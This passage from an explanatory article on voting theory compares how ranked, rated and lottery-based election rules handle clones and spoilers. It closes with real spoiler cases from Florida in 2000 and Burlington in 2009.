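The best-known weaker condition is *independence of clones*, which Tideman proposed in 1987. A set of **clones** contains at least two candidates, but not all of them, and no voter ranks an outsider between two members. A rule satisfies the condition if removing one clone never changes which candidates outside the set win or whether some member of the set wins.

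This condition rules out the purest form of vote splitting, as well as the Borda tactic of nominating a slightly worse copy of one's own candidate. Plurality and the Borda count both fail it. Instant-runoff voting passes because when a clone is eliminated, the ballots counted for it move to the remaining clones. Schulze's rule and Split Cycle also pass.

Ranked pairs satisfies independence of clones as long as no two margins are tied, apart from ties that the clones create. Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman's original version can fail when there are other ties. Zavist and Tideman fixed this in 1989 by letting one voter's ballot break ties, but the rule then no longer treats all voters alike. Tideman has since suggested declaring every candidate a winner who would win with at least one voter's ballot breaking the ties.

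Minimax fails independence of clones. Suppose that 50 of 90 voters prefer B to A, so B wins. B's party then replaces B with three clones. A third of the voters rank them B1 B2 B3, a third B2 B3 B1 and a third B3 B1 B2. Each clone still beats A by 10 votes but loses to another clone by 30. Minimax elects A because its worst loss is only by 10, even though A loses to every clone.

Kemeny's rule fails because it counts each clone's result against another candidate separately. In the 100-voter cycle, it chooses the order A, B, C, which overturns only C's 20-vote win over A. If a clone, C2, joins and every voter ranks it just below C, keeping A first would overturn two 20-vote wins, while the order B, C, C2, A overturns only A's 30-vote win over B. Adding a clone of the last-placed candidate therefore changes the winner from A to B.

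Independence of clones does not apply to two similar candidates if even one voter ranks an outsider between them, because they are then not clones. It also allows an outsider to affect which clone wins. Suppose that 40 voters rank the candidates A B B2, 25 rank them B B2 A and 35 rank them B2 B A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B, and B2 then beats A by 60 to 40. If A had not stood, B would have beaten B2 by 65 to 35.

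Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, *composition consistency*, that rules this out. It requires a rule to give the same result as first choosing among the groups of clones and then choosing within the winning group. Most well-known clone-proof rules fail it, although one variant of ranked pairs passes.

### Immunity to spoilers

In that last example, A loses but keeps B from winning, although B beats A by 60 to 40. Holliday and Pacuit designed **immunity to spoilers** to exclude such cases. Suppose that x would win without y, and that more voters prefer x to y than the reverse. If y joins the race and does not win, x must still be a winner. *Near immunity* requires this only when x would be the only winner without y.

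The condition does not apply if y beats x, because y's candidacy is then a reason not to elect x, as Adam's was in the example with Alice and Bob. Holliday (2025) argues in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* that no reasonable rule could satisfy the condition without this exception.

Minimax and Split Cycle satisfy immunity. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count fail even near immunity with three candidates. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule fail it in the four-candidate election, where adding D turns A from the sole winner into a loser. Schulze's rule also fails near immunity, but Holliday and Pacuit note that it does so only with at least five candidates.

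Minimax passes partly because the condition applies only to newcomers who lose. For example, if the clones B1, B2 and B3 are the only candidates, they tie. If A then joins, A loses to each of them head-to-head by 10 votes but still wins the election. A doesn't count as a spoiler because A wins, but the clones' supporters have at least as much reason to complain as they would about a spoiler.

A stronger condition, *stability for winners*, covers this too. It requires x to remain a winner whenever x would win without y and a majority prefers x to y, whether or not y wins. Minimax fails this condition. Split Cycle satisfies it because adding y can create cycles but cannot remove any, so it can cancel defeats among the other candidates but not create new ones. Nor can y defeat x, since a defeat requires a head-to-head win.

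### Candidates outside the Smith set

Another approach ignores candidates outside the cycle at the top. The **Smith set** is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the four-candidate election it contains everyone, because A beats D, D beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

*Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives* requires that removing a candidate outside the Smith set never change the winners. It implies a restricted version of Arrow's IIA. If two profiles have the same Smith set, and every voter ranks its members the same way in both, the same candidates must win.

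A rule that satisfies this condition can elect only members of the Smith set, so it must be a Condorcet rule. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count therefore fail. Minimax is a Condorcet rule, but it also fails because it elects A in the example with A and the three clones, where the Smith set is B1, B2 and B3. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Kemeny's rule and Split Cycle all pass.

The condition offers no protection within the Smith set. It says nothing about D in the four-candidate election, or about any three-candidate cycle.

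### Local IIA

The economist Peyton Young weakened Arrow's condition in a different way. His version, **local IIA**, requires any group of candidates in consecutive places in the social ranking to stay in the same order if everyone else is removed from the ballots. Removing the last-placed candidate therefore cannot change the winner, and removing the winner moves everyone else up one place.

In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young calls this condition "a slight weakening" of IIA and uses it to characterise Kemeny's rule, which Condorcet had proposed in rudimentary form. Kemeny's rule satisfies the condition because rearranging the block does not affect any comparison with alternatives outside it. If there were a better order for the block after the other alternatives were removed, the rule could have used that order in the full ranking too.

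Ranked pairs also passes. Zavist and Tideman showed that a ranking comes from ranked pairs exactly when, for any x ranked above y, a chain of results leads down the ranking from x to y with no margin smaller than y's margin over x. The chain uses only x, y and candidates ranked between them, so removing candidates outside a block of consecutively ranked candidates leaves the chains within the block intact.

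Few other rules satisfy local IIA. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* points out that a rule satisfying local IIA and the majority criterion must also satisfy the Smith-set condition. Leaving ties aside, each candidate in the ranking must beat the one directly below. A candidate outside the Smith set therefore cannot be directly above a member, so the members take the top places, and removing outsiders does not change their order. Plurality, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and minimax fail the Smith-set condition, so they also fail local IIA.

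Schulze's rule satisfies the Smith-set condition but fails local IIA. In the four-candidate election, it ranks the candidates A, B, D, C, placing A directly above B even though B would beat A in a two-way race.

Local IIA still allows a candidate in the middle of the ranking to be a spoiler. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both rank the four candidates B, A, D, C. If D, in third place, withdraws, the order becomes A, C, B, and B drops from first to last.

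### Independence of irrelevant defeats

In 1980, the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested that the comparison of A and B may depend on how each does against C and D, but not on how C does against D. Holliday adapts this principle to rules that choose a winner from the margins. Suppose a rule elects only A. If the only margin that changes is between two candidates other than A and B, the rule must not switch to electing only B.

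Minimax and the Borda count satisfy this condition because each candidate's score depends only on that candidate's own head-to-head contests. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule fail it, because both elect B in the four-candidate election but would have elected A if C had beaten D instead of losing.

Schulze's rule can fail with five candidates. Suppose A beats C by 20 votes, C beats D by 16, D beats B by 14, B beats A by 10, B beats E by 20 and E beats D by 18. A and C lose their other contests by 2 votes each. A wins, and ranks above B because the chain from A through C and D to B has strength 14, while the strongest chain from B to A has strength 10. If D beats C instead, no chain leads from A to B, and B wins.

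Split Cycle passes, which can be proved by contradiction. Under this rule, a win counts as a defeat only if its margin is greater than the strength of every chain leading back from the loser to the winner. Suppose that changing the result between C and D causes A to be defeated and B to escape defeat. Then a chain that included C's win over D must have protected A before the change, and a chain that includes D's win over C must protect B after it. The unchanged parts of these chains, together with the wins against A and B, form two other chains, one leading from A to the candidate who defeats A after the change and one from B to the candidate who defeated B before it. Each is at least as strong as the smaller of those two wins, so the smaller win cannot be a defeat, which contradicts the assumption.

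Holliday recommends a simpler rule for general elections with four or five candidates, such as Alaska's. The rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties in favour of the one with the smallest loss. In the four-candidate election, A and B have two wins each, and A is elected because A lost by 10 and B by 12. The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant defeats and immunity to spoilers. It also satisfies the Smith-set condition, because removing a candidate outside the Smith set takes one win from every member of the set. But it fails independence of clones. In the 100-voter cycle, adding C2 gives B a second win, and B replaces A as the winner.

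On its own, independence of irrelevant defeats does little to prevent spoilers. The Borda count satisfies it and fails all the other conditions here.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Clones | Smith set | Local IIA | Immunity to spoilers | Irrelevant defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No | No | – |
| Instant-runoff voting | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Borda count | No | No | No | No | Yes |
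| Minimax | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most wins, smallest loss | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

A dash means the condition does not apply. Plurality and instant-runoff voting use more than the margins, while Split Cycle and Holliday's rule select winners without ranking everyone. The entry for ranked pairs under clones assumes no awkward ties.

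The table leaves out conditions made to fit how a particular rule counts votes, such as Maskin's modified IIA, which the Borda count satisfies. It also leaves out Baigent's weak IIA, which forbids only ranking x above y in one profile and y above x in another when every voter ranks the two the same way in both. Split Cycle satisfies weak IIA, because x can defeat y only if a majority prefers x to y, and that majority is the same in both profiles. Schulze's rule violates it, because it ranks A above B in the four-candidate election but would rank B above A if every voter moved C and D to the bottom. Holliday and Pacuit have used Coherent IIA, a related but stronger condition, to characterise Split Cycle.

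### What the better rules cost

Split Cycle has the best record in the table, though partly because it declares ties. In the four-candidate election, A remains a winner when D joins, so the rule satisfies immunity to spoilers, but A now shares the win with B. If the same voters settled the tie in a runoff, B would beat A by 10 votes, and A would lose the election because D joined.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that with four or more candidates, any rule that satisfies stability for winners and a mild assumption about three-candidate cycles will keep producing these ties, however many people vote. They also estimate how common the ties are when every ranking is equally likely, which they regard as a worst case. In very large electorates, Split Cycle then picks an average of 1.01 winners with four candidates, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. With four candidates and no tied margins, there can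 be at most two winners, so an average of 1.01 means that about one election in a hundred ends in a tie.

Schulze's rule and ranked pairs are more decisive than Split Cycle, but they often sacrifice stability. In simulations with seven candidates, when Schulze's rule chose fewer winners than Split Cycle, over half the time it excluded someone who would have won without a rival whom they beat head to head. For ranked pairs, the figure was around 85% with six or seven candidates. Under both rules, and under Kemeny's rule, a candidate can also lose because more people who rank that candidate first turn out to vote.

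Minimax avoids that problem and rarely produces ties, but it can elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the same is true of any rule for up to four candidates that treats candidates alike, depends only on the order of the margins by size, and meets three conditions. The rule must satisfy near immunity, never penalise a candidate for gaining voters who rank them first, and always make a tied candidate the outright winner if one voter moves them from last place to first. Split Cycle avoids this result because one voter's change does not always break its ties.

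Kemeny's rule is hard to compute. Four candidates have only 24 possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800, and no known method stays fast in every case as the number of candidates grows. This matters little with only a handful of candidates, where the rule's failure with clones is the more serious objection.

Instant-runoff voting is the only rule in the table that is both clone-proof and common in public elections, but it is still vulnerable to the centre squeeze.

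### Which rules come closest

Split Cycle comes closest if ties are acceptable, since it satisfies every condition in the table that applies to it. A club can accept an occasional tie if it can hold another vote or is willing to draw lots. A public election usually needs a rule that always produces a single winner, so the choice depends on which failures matter most.

If parties can nominate as many candidates as they like, independence of clones is hard to give up, which favours ranked pairs or Schulze's rule. Ranked pairs is better if the whole ranking matters, for example when the runner-up replaces a winner who withdraws, because it also satisfies local IIA. If a primary has already reduced the field to four or five, flooding the ballot with clones is harder, so immunity to spoilers matters more. Holliday's rule is then the better choice, and it is also the easiest to explain.

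The choice among the Condorcet rules matters only in elections without a Condorcet winner.

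## Whether ratings or lotteries escape the problem

Arrow's theorem does not cover rules based on ratings, such as approval voting, score voting and majority judgment, or rules that choose the winner by lottery. Being outside the theorem does not by itself make these rules immune to spoilers.

### If ratings stay fixed

In the earlier score voting example, five voters graded three candidates from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.6 for A, 2.4 for C and 1.8 for B. If B withdraws and every voter keeps the same grades for A and C, A still leads C by 2.6 to 2.4. A candidate's average depends only on that candidate's own grades, so no rival can change it by joining or leaving. The same is true of a candidate's number of approvals. As long as ratings stay fixed, score voting and approval voting satisfy contraction consistency and never have a spoiler.

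The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's IIA for graded ballots: if no voter's grade for x or y differs between two profiles, the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both. One rule that satisfies this is *median grading*, which ranks candidates by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, at least three, it also meets Arrow's other conditions, including the one that rules out a dictator. For example, if Ann grades A good and B poor, and everyone else does the reverse, A's median grade is poor and B's is good, so B ranks above A despite Ann's preference.

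This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the restated condition is weaker than the original. Suppose the first two of the five voters raise C's grade to 3, still below the 4 they give A. C's average rises to 3.0 and C overtakes A, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer. Score voting therefore violates IIA as Arrow stated it for rankings, but it satisfies the restated version, which does not apply here because two voters changed a grade.

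The argument from majority cycles does not apply to ratings either, because it assumes that a rule follows the majority when only two candidates run. In the example, A wins with or without B, even though three of the five voters originally grade C above A.

Majority judgment, devised by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, is a more elaborate form of median grading. It mainly adds a way to separate candidates who have the same middle grade. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) describes how a jury of six at a Paris university used it in 2015 to rank six students for fellowships. Two of the students, B and C, received these grades.

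| Judge | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Passable |
| 2 | Very Good | Excellent |
| 3 | Very Good | Good |
| 4 | Very Good | Very Good |
| 5 | Good | Very Good |
| 6 | Very Good | Excellent |

When each student's grades are listed from best to worst, the middle two are Very Good for both students. The rule then compares the next grade out on each side, which gives Very Good twice for B and Excellent and Good for C. Neither pair is better in both places, so the rule ranks B higher because the jury agrees more closely on B. The other four students' grades do not affect this result. But three judges graded C higher and only two graded B higher, so majority judgment, like score voting, can overrule a majority.

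Balinski and Laraki think majorities sometimes deserve to lose. They point to what they call the domination paradox, which occurs in the five voters' original grades. A's grades in descending order are 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and C's are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1. A does at least as well as C in every place and better in one, yet a majority prefers C. This is a good argument for A if a 4 from one voter means the same as a 4 from another. Otherwise, comparing the two lists makes little sense.

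### When voters rescale

Ratings may not stay fixed when the field changes. Suppose 100 voters score three candidates from 0 to 10.

| Number of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 550 | 890 | 135 |

B wins with 890 points to A's 550. If C withdraws and nobody changes a score, B still wins. But the 55 voters gave B an 8 partly because C was so much worse. With only A and B left, they may use the whole scale and give B a 0. A would then win by 550 to 450, which would make C a spoiler.

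When two candidates run and every voter gives one the maximum score and the other the minimum, score voting is the same as majority rule. The proof that every rule that reduces to majority rule with two candidates sometimes has a spoiler then applies to it. Approval voting has the same problem. Suppose each of 100 voters approves every candidate they score above the average of those running. With C in the race, all 100 approve B and 55 approve A, so B wins. Without C, A wins by 55 approvals to 45.

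Majority judgment would elect A in this example whether or not C ran, because more than half the voters give A a 10. But it is not immune to the problem, because in the earlier 100-voter cycle, whichever candidate it elects would lose a two-way race against another candidate if voters used the full scale.

Voters have a good reason to rescale. As *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) points out, a voter who wants as much influence as possible will always give their favourite the highest score and their least favourite a zero. The rule in that paper does this for them. If a voter's highest score is m and their lowest is n, on a scale from 0 to k, the count replaces each score s with

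> k(s − n)/(m − n).

In the paper's example, a wins with 14 points to b's 12 and c's 8. If c leaves, the formula stretches the scores on some ballots, which raises b to 16 points, and b wins. A voting rule that includes this adjustment therefore has the spoiler problem.

Rated rules satisfy the condition if voters use an absolute scale, one that does not depend on who is running (Electowiki, *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

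### Why strength of preference is not enough

Ratings contain more information than rankings, but that alone is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility. In 1970, Amartya Sen replaced each voter's ranking with *cardinal utilities*, numbers whose differences show how much more the voter likes one candidate than another. He showed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that the impossibility remains unless we can also compare these numbers between people.

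Cardinal utility, like temperature, has an arbitrary zero point and unit. If we cannot compare utilities between people, each voter may have a different zero and unit, and the result must not depend on which we choose. Suppose a voter has a utility of 10 for A and 8 for B. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting 40 gives 10 for A and 0 for B, which describes the same preferences on another scale. We therefore cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether the preference is narrow or wide. We can tell only the order of A and B, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

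A third candidate would let us measure the gap between A and B. If the same voter has a utility of 0 for C, then B is four fifths of the way from C to A, and this stays true however we rescale the numbers. But under independence, we can't use C to compare A and B. A rule that responds to strength of preference therefore needs either a scale with the same meaning for every voter or a weaker independence condition.

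### A common language of grades

Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, argue that voters should grade candidates on a shared scale, using words that everyone understands alike, as judges do with wines, dives and piano recitals. They distinguish these grades from utilities because a voter's satisfaction with a result depends on the alternatives. In 2002, for example, many French socialists who detested the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, were delighted to see him crush the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. They could have graded Chirac "Acceptable" whoever opposed him.

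The result also depends on the question voters answer. In a French poll from March 2007, 60% of respondents said that François Bayrou would be a good president, 59% said so of Nicolas Sarkozy and 49% of Ségolène Royal. When the pollsters asked whom people wanted to win, Royal came first with 36%, ahead of Bayrou with 33% and Sarkozy with 29%. Majority judgment ballots use the first kind of question.

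Balinski and Laraki tested such a ballot in three precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris, during the first round of the 2007 French presidential election. After voting officially, 1,752 of 2,360 voters also graded all twelve candidates on a six-step scale from "Excellent" to "to Reject", with most of the grades familiar from French schools. Only 52% of the 1,733 valid ballots gave any candidate an "Excellent". This suggests that many people do not automatically adjust their grades to span the whole scale for the candidates who are running. But the experiment could not affect the election, so voters had no reason to exaggerate.

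The three precincts used each grade at similar rates. In each precinct, the average ballot contained 0.7 grades of "Excellent" and between 4.3 and 4.8 of "to Reject". Balinski and Laraki take this as evidence of a common language, but precincts with the same mix of strict and lenient graders would also have matching averages. Their second test compared random samples of the ballots, which would tend to match even if the words meant different things to different voters.

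The philosopher Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. Balinski and Laraki never define a common language precisely, according to the Encyclopedia.

A rating method can satisfy independence and still choose a candidate who would lose a head-to-head vote. In Orsay's 12th precinct, Royal and Bayrou both had a middle grade of "Good", each with more grades above it than below. Royal finished first because 42.4% of her grades were above "Good", compared with 40.8% of his. If voters' grades stayed fixed, she would win on grades whether two candidates ran or twelve. Yet the same ballots imply that Bayrou would have beaten her in a head-to-head vote by 53.5% to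 46.5%, counting equal grades as half a vote for each.

Arrow became more favorable to this approach late in life. In a 2012 interview, which the Encyclopedia quotes, he described a ballot on which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, such as very good, good and bad. He said that his theorem did not include this possibility, which "changes the nature of voting".

Maskin is much more sceptical. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can test the claim by offering them the choice, but he knows of no such test for how strongly they prefer it. Offering people gambles reveals their attitude to risk, which he considers different from strength of preference and of doubtful moral relevance in an election. He also doubts that politics has suitable standards. In a radio interview reposted in Shentrup (2017), *Eric Maskin on Range Voting*, he said that Olympic judges have well-defined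 criteria for diving, but that it is less clear how to judge candidates.

Maskin also objects that ratings give voters a reason to exaggerate even when only two candidates run. In the rescaling example, the 55 voters can make A win a two-way race by giving B a 0 instead of an honest 8. Under majority rule, a voter choosing between two candidates can never gain by misreporting.

Medians reduce this incentive. A voter whose grade for Royal is already above Royal's median grade cannot help her by raising it. Balinski and Laraki show that nobody who prefers Royal to Bayrou can both raise her standing and lower his, and that some of these voters can do neither. They estimate that if 38% of the Royal supporters who could make a difference had exaggerated, Bayrou would still have narrowly finished first across the three precincts. If all those able to lower his standing had done so, Royal would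 have overtaken him.

### Whether ratings depend on the other candidates

A direct test would give comparable groups of voters different lists of candidates and compare their grades for the candidates on both lists. The French field experiments varied the grading scale instead. For *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (2017), Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues ran an experiment at five polling stations during the first round of the 2012 presidential election. Of the 4,319 voters they invited, 2,340 took part. Each voter marked an approval ballot and a ballot with a longer grading scale for the same ten candidates.

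| Place | Scale on the longer ballot |
|---|---|
| Saint-Étienne | 0, 1, 2 |
| Louvigny | −1, 0, 1 |
| Strasbourg | 0 to 20 |

The first two scales both have three steps, so changing the labels should make no difference to a voter with fixed opinions. Baujard and colleagues found that the labels did make a difference, and affected some candidates more than others, apparently because a negative grade has a symbolic force that a zero lacks. They found no comparable difference between the scales from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 20. These comparisons are between different towns, so they depend on weighting the ballots to match the national vote.

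Voters were much more consistent about the order of candidates. They seldom approved one candidate and rejected another on the first ballot, then graded the rejected one higher on the second. This difference is a difficulty for rated rules, which need the level of each grade to be stable as well as the order.

An experiment on medical examiners tests the effect of context more directly. UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) reports that researchers asked physicians in England and Wales to grade videos of young doctors, who followed scripts for good, borderline and poor performances. Some physicians saw the good performances first and others the poor ones, and then all graded the same borderline performances. Those who had just watched poor work gave grades 30% to 100% better, depending on the case. Voters seem unlikely to be less susceptible to this effect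 than experienced assessors applying professional standards.

Data from a Finnish project in which people rated policy ideas online from one to five stars suggest the opposite. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports that after giving an idea one star, users gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After giving five stars, they gave one star 22% of the time and five stars 39%. The paper concludes that each rating greatly influenced the next. But generous users tend to give high ratings throughout and harsh users low ones, which could produce the same pattern without any influence.

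Psychologists have studied the effects of context mostly through choices, using *decoys*. A decoy is worse than one of two existing options in every respect, but worse than the other only in some. Adding a decoy often makes the option that beats it in every respect more popular, which is called the attraction effect. Castillo lists demonstrations in choices between consumer products, job candidates, medications and political candidates, and in choices made by bees and frogs.

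By this logic, a minor candidate could help the major candidate they most resemble. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2018) apply the idea to the 2000 American presidential election, in which Ralph Nader ran to the left of the Democrat Al Gore. They note that Nader's entry should have helped Gore according to the attraction effect, whereas the usual worry about vote splitting is that it hurt him.

Such results may not carry over well to elections. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) argues that the effect looks more robust than it is, because most demonstrations describe the options with small tables of numbers. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, report that a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues used films instead and found an effect of precisely zero. Rath et al. suspect that in recent studies that failed to find the effect, the decoys were not clearly worse than the option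 they were meant to favour. Even if this explanation is right, it does not make the effect more important in politics, because voters rarely meet a candidate who is plainly worse than another in every respect.

A decoy that changes which of two candidates voters prefer would also change their ranked ballots, so it is no special objection to ratings. Arrow's IIA does not apply in that case, because voters have changed their order of the pair. A decoy that changes grades without changing that order matters more here. If a weak rival raises everyone's grade for A by one point and for B by two, the winner under score voting may change even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order.

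### Drawing the winner by lot

The simplest lottery is **random ballot**. Officials draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate at the top, or adopt the whole ballot as the social ranking. With the eleven ballots from the opening example (5 A B C, 4 C B A and 2 B C A), A wins with probability 5/11, C with 4/11 and B with 2/11.

Under random ballot, the chance that the social ranking has x above y is the share of voters who prefer x to y. That share doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a third candidate, so random ballot satisfies a version of Arrow's IIA for probabilities. It also respects unanimous preferences and treats all voters alike. The voter drawn is a dictator, but nobody knows in advance who it will be.

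Removing a candidate cannot lower anyone else's chance of winning, because the others keep the ballots they already had. But it can change who is most likely to win. Without B, C's chance rises to 6/11 and A's stays at 5/11.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates and no ties on the ballots, random ballot is the only method that treats voters alike, never rewards an insincere vote and never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. But under random ballot, B wins less than a fifth of the time even though B is the Condorcet winner, and a candidate whom 99% of voters rank last can still win if the other 1% rank them first.

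In 2020, the economist Florian Brandl and the computer scientist Felix Brandt found a rule that uses majority preferences to choose a lottery over the candidates. In their model, both voters and society compare lotteries as well as candidates. A voter prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the candidate they like better when one is drawn from each. These preferences need not be transitive, but they must be regular enough to guarantee that every set of candidates has a best lottery. Under those assumptions, theirs is the only rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA, the Pareto condition and equal treatment of voters.

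That rule compares two lotteries by the average margin between the candidates drawn from them. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best lottery elects that candidate with certainty. In the 100-voter cycle, A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. The best lottery gives A a 50% chance, B 20% and C 30%. Against B, it gains an average of 15 votes from A's chance (50% of 30) and loses 15 from C's (30% of 50), so the average margin is zero. The average margins against A and C are also zero, so no candidate beats the lottery.

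Leaving ties aside, a candidate with no chance of winning under this rule can never change the others' chances by withdrawing. But B has a 20% chance. If B withdraws, C is certain to beat A, so A's chance falls from 50% to zero. If B stays and the draw elects A, C's supporters can say that C would have won without B, which is the usual complaint about a spoiler.

The assumption about voters is also hard to accept in general. It implies that anyone who ranks A first, B second and C third prefers a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to having B for certain. A voter who likes A and B almost equally, and thinks C would be a disaster, would surely choose B.

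### Using lotteries to measure preferences

Lotteries can also supply the missing scale, even if no election is decided by lot. If a voter finds B exactly as good as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, then B is four fifths of the way from C to A for that voter. **Relative utilitarianism** scores each voter's worst option 0 and best option 1, uses such comparisons to score the rest, and ranks the options by their total scores. If the scores in the rescaling example come from such comparisons, B has 89 points, A 55 and C 13.5.

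Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They replaced IIA with *independence of redundant alternatives*. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is as good for every voter. Since such an option adds nothing new, it must not affect how society ranks the others. C is not redundant in the example, because 55 voters think it worse than any lottery over A and B.

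Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, stay closer to Arrow but separate two of his requirements. Their version of IIA requires that society's ranking of the available options not depend on opinions about unavailable ones. *Menu independence*, which they say Arrow assumed implicitly, requires that removing an option not change the ranking of the rest. Together, these conditions conflict with equal treatment of voters, respect for unanimous preferences and consistent social preferences over lotteries. Weakening either IIA or menu independence removes the conflict and leads to a form of relative utilitarianism.

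| Condition weakened | What sets each voter's 0 and 1 | With C | After C withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | The worst and best candidates running | B wins 89–55 | A wins 55–45 |
| IIA | The worst and best of all possible candidates | B wins 89–55 | B wins 89–55 |

In the first row, C is a spoiler. In the second, C's withdrawal changes nothing, but voters' opinions of C still affect the result after C withdraws. If the 55 voters decided that C was better than B, without changing their minds about A and B, B would become their worst option and drop to 0, and A would win by 55 to 45.

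Peitler and Schlag give an example for each change. Their example against menu independence comes from Sen. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one when there are two, because taking one then no longer means taking the last. Their example against IIA, which they credit to Pearce, involves five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x. To show how little one toy matters, Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary outcomes, in each of which a different one of the four dies.

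Both of their conditions still protect the result from some options. They call an option *comparable* if each voter finds it as good as some lottery over the others, though the lottery may differ from voter to voter. If a comparable candidate withdraws, the ranking of the rest must not change. Any candidate who is neither the outright best nor worst for any voter is comparable. But in a large electorate, almost everyone on the ballot is somebody's favourite or last choice, so the guarantee covers few real candidates. Their proof that no other rule meets the conditions also requires at least 2n + 4 possible options for n voters, which is 204 for an electorate of 100.

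Setting everyone's range from 0 to 1 treats the distance between best and worst as equally important for all of them, without measuring how much each person cares. The result can also depend heavily on which options we include. If x and y are the only options for the five children, x wins by 4 points to 1. With the four imaginary deaths on the list, y wins with almost 5 points to x's 4. For an election, somebody would have to decide which non-candidates to include, and then ask every voter about them.

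## Spoilers in real elections

Whether a losing candidate was a spoiler depends on whom that candidate's supporters would otherwise have chosen. Ranked ballots record much of this, so anyone with the ballot data can remove a candidate and count again. A plurality ballot records only one choice, so the argument that Ralph Nader was a spoiler in Florida in 2000, the most famous American case, relies on inferring what his supporters would have done without him.

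### Florida, 2000

George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and Florida decided the presidency. The official returns for the four leading candidates were as follows.

| Candidate | Votes in Florida |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush (Republican) | 2,912,790 |
| Al Gore (Democrat) | 2,912,253 |
| Ralph Nader (Green) | 97,488 |
| Pat Buchanan (Reform) | 17,484 |

In Florida in 2000, Ralph Nader's vote total was about 180 times George W. Bush's margin over Al Gore. If Nader had not run and all his supporters had voted for Bush or Gore instead, Gore would have needed only 50.3% of them to win the state.

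Surveys and ballot studies both suggest that Gore would have gained enough votes to win Florida in 2000 if Nader had not run. Nader has cited exit polls in which 38% of his voters would otherwise have chosen Gore and 25% Bush, with the rest staying at home. In Florida, those shares would have given Gore a net gain of about 12,700 votes. The political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis studied about three million Florida ballots, which also recorded votes for other offices. They concluded in 2007 that at least 40% of Nader's voters there would have chosen Bush over Gore, which would suggest that Nader's supporters were much less Democratic than is usually assumed. But a 60–40 split would still have given Gore a net gain of about 19,500 votes if they had all voted, and enough to win if only 3% had.

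Nader was therefore very probably a spoiler, although no recount can confirm it. The margin was only 537 votes, so many other things also decided the result. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that the confusing "butterfly" ballot in Palm Beach County led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Buchanan by mistake. If Nader had not run, both main campaigns might also have spent their time and money differently.

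### Burlington, 2009

The earlier instant-runoff example with candidates R, D and P simplified the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The real election had five named candidates. The last three remaining were Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, Andy Montroll, a Democrat, and Kurt Wright, a Republican. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots as they stood after the other candidates were eliminated.

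| First among the three | Ballots | Kiss next | Montroll next | Wright next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 3,297 | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 |
| Kiss | 2,982 | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 |
| Montroll | 2,554 | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 |

Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 votes to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, who would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Wright was therefore a spoiler, even though he had the most first-choice votes.

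Montroll would probably have beaten Kiss in a race without Wright, but this is not certain because 1,289 Wright ballots ranked neither of them. Kiss would have needed 940 of those voters, or 73%, to win. The Wright voters who did state a preference between the two favoured Montroll by three to one.

A small change to the same ballots would show a violation of Arrow's IIA. If 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second had swapped the two, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have won instead of Kiss, even though no voter would have changed their order of Montroll and Kiss.

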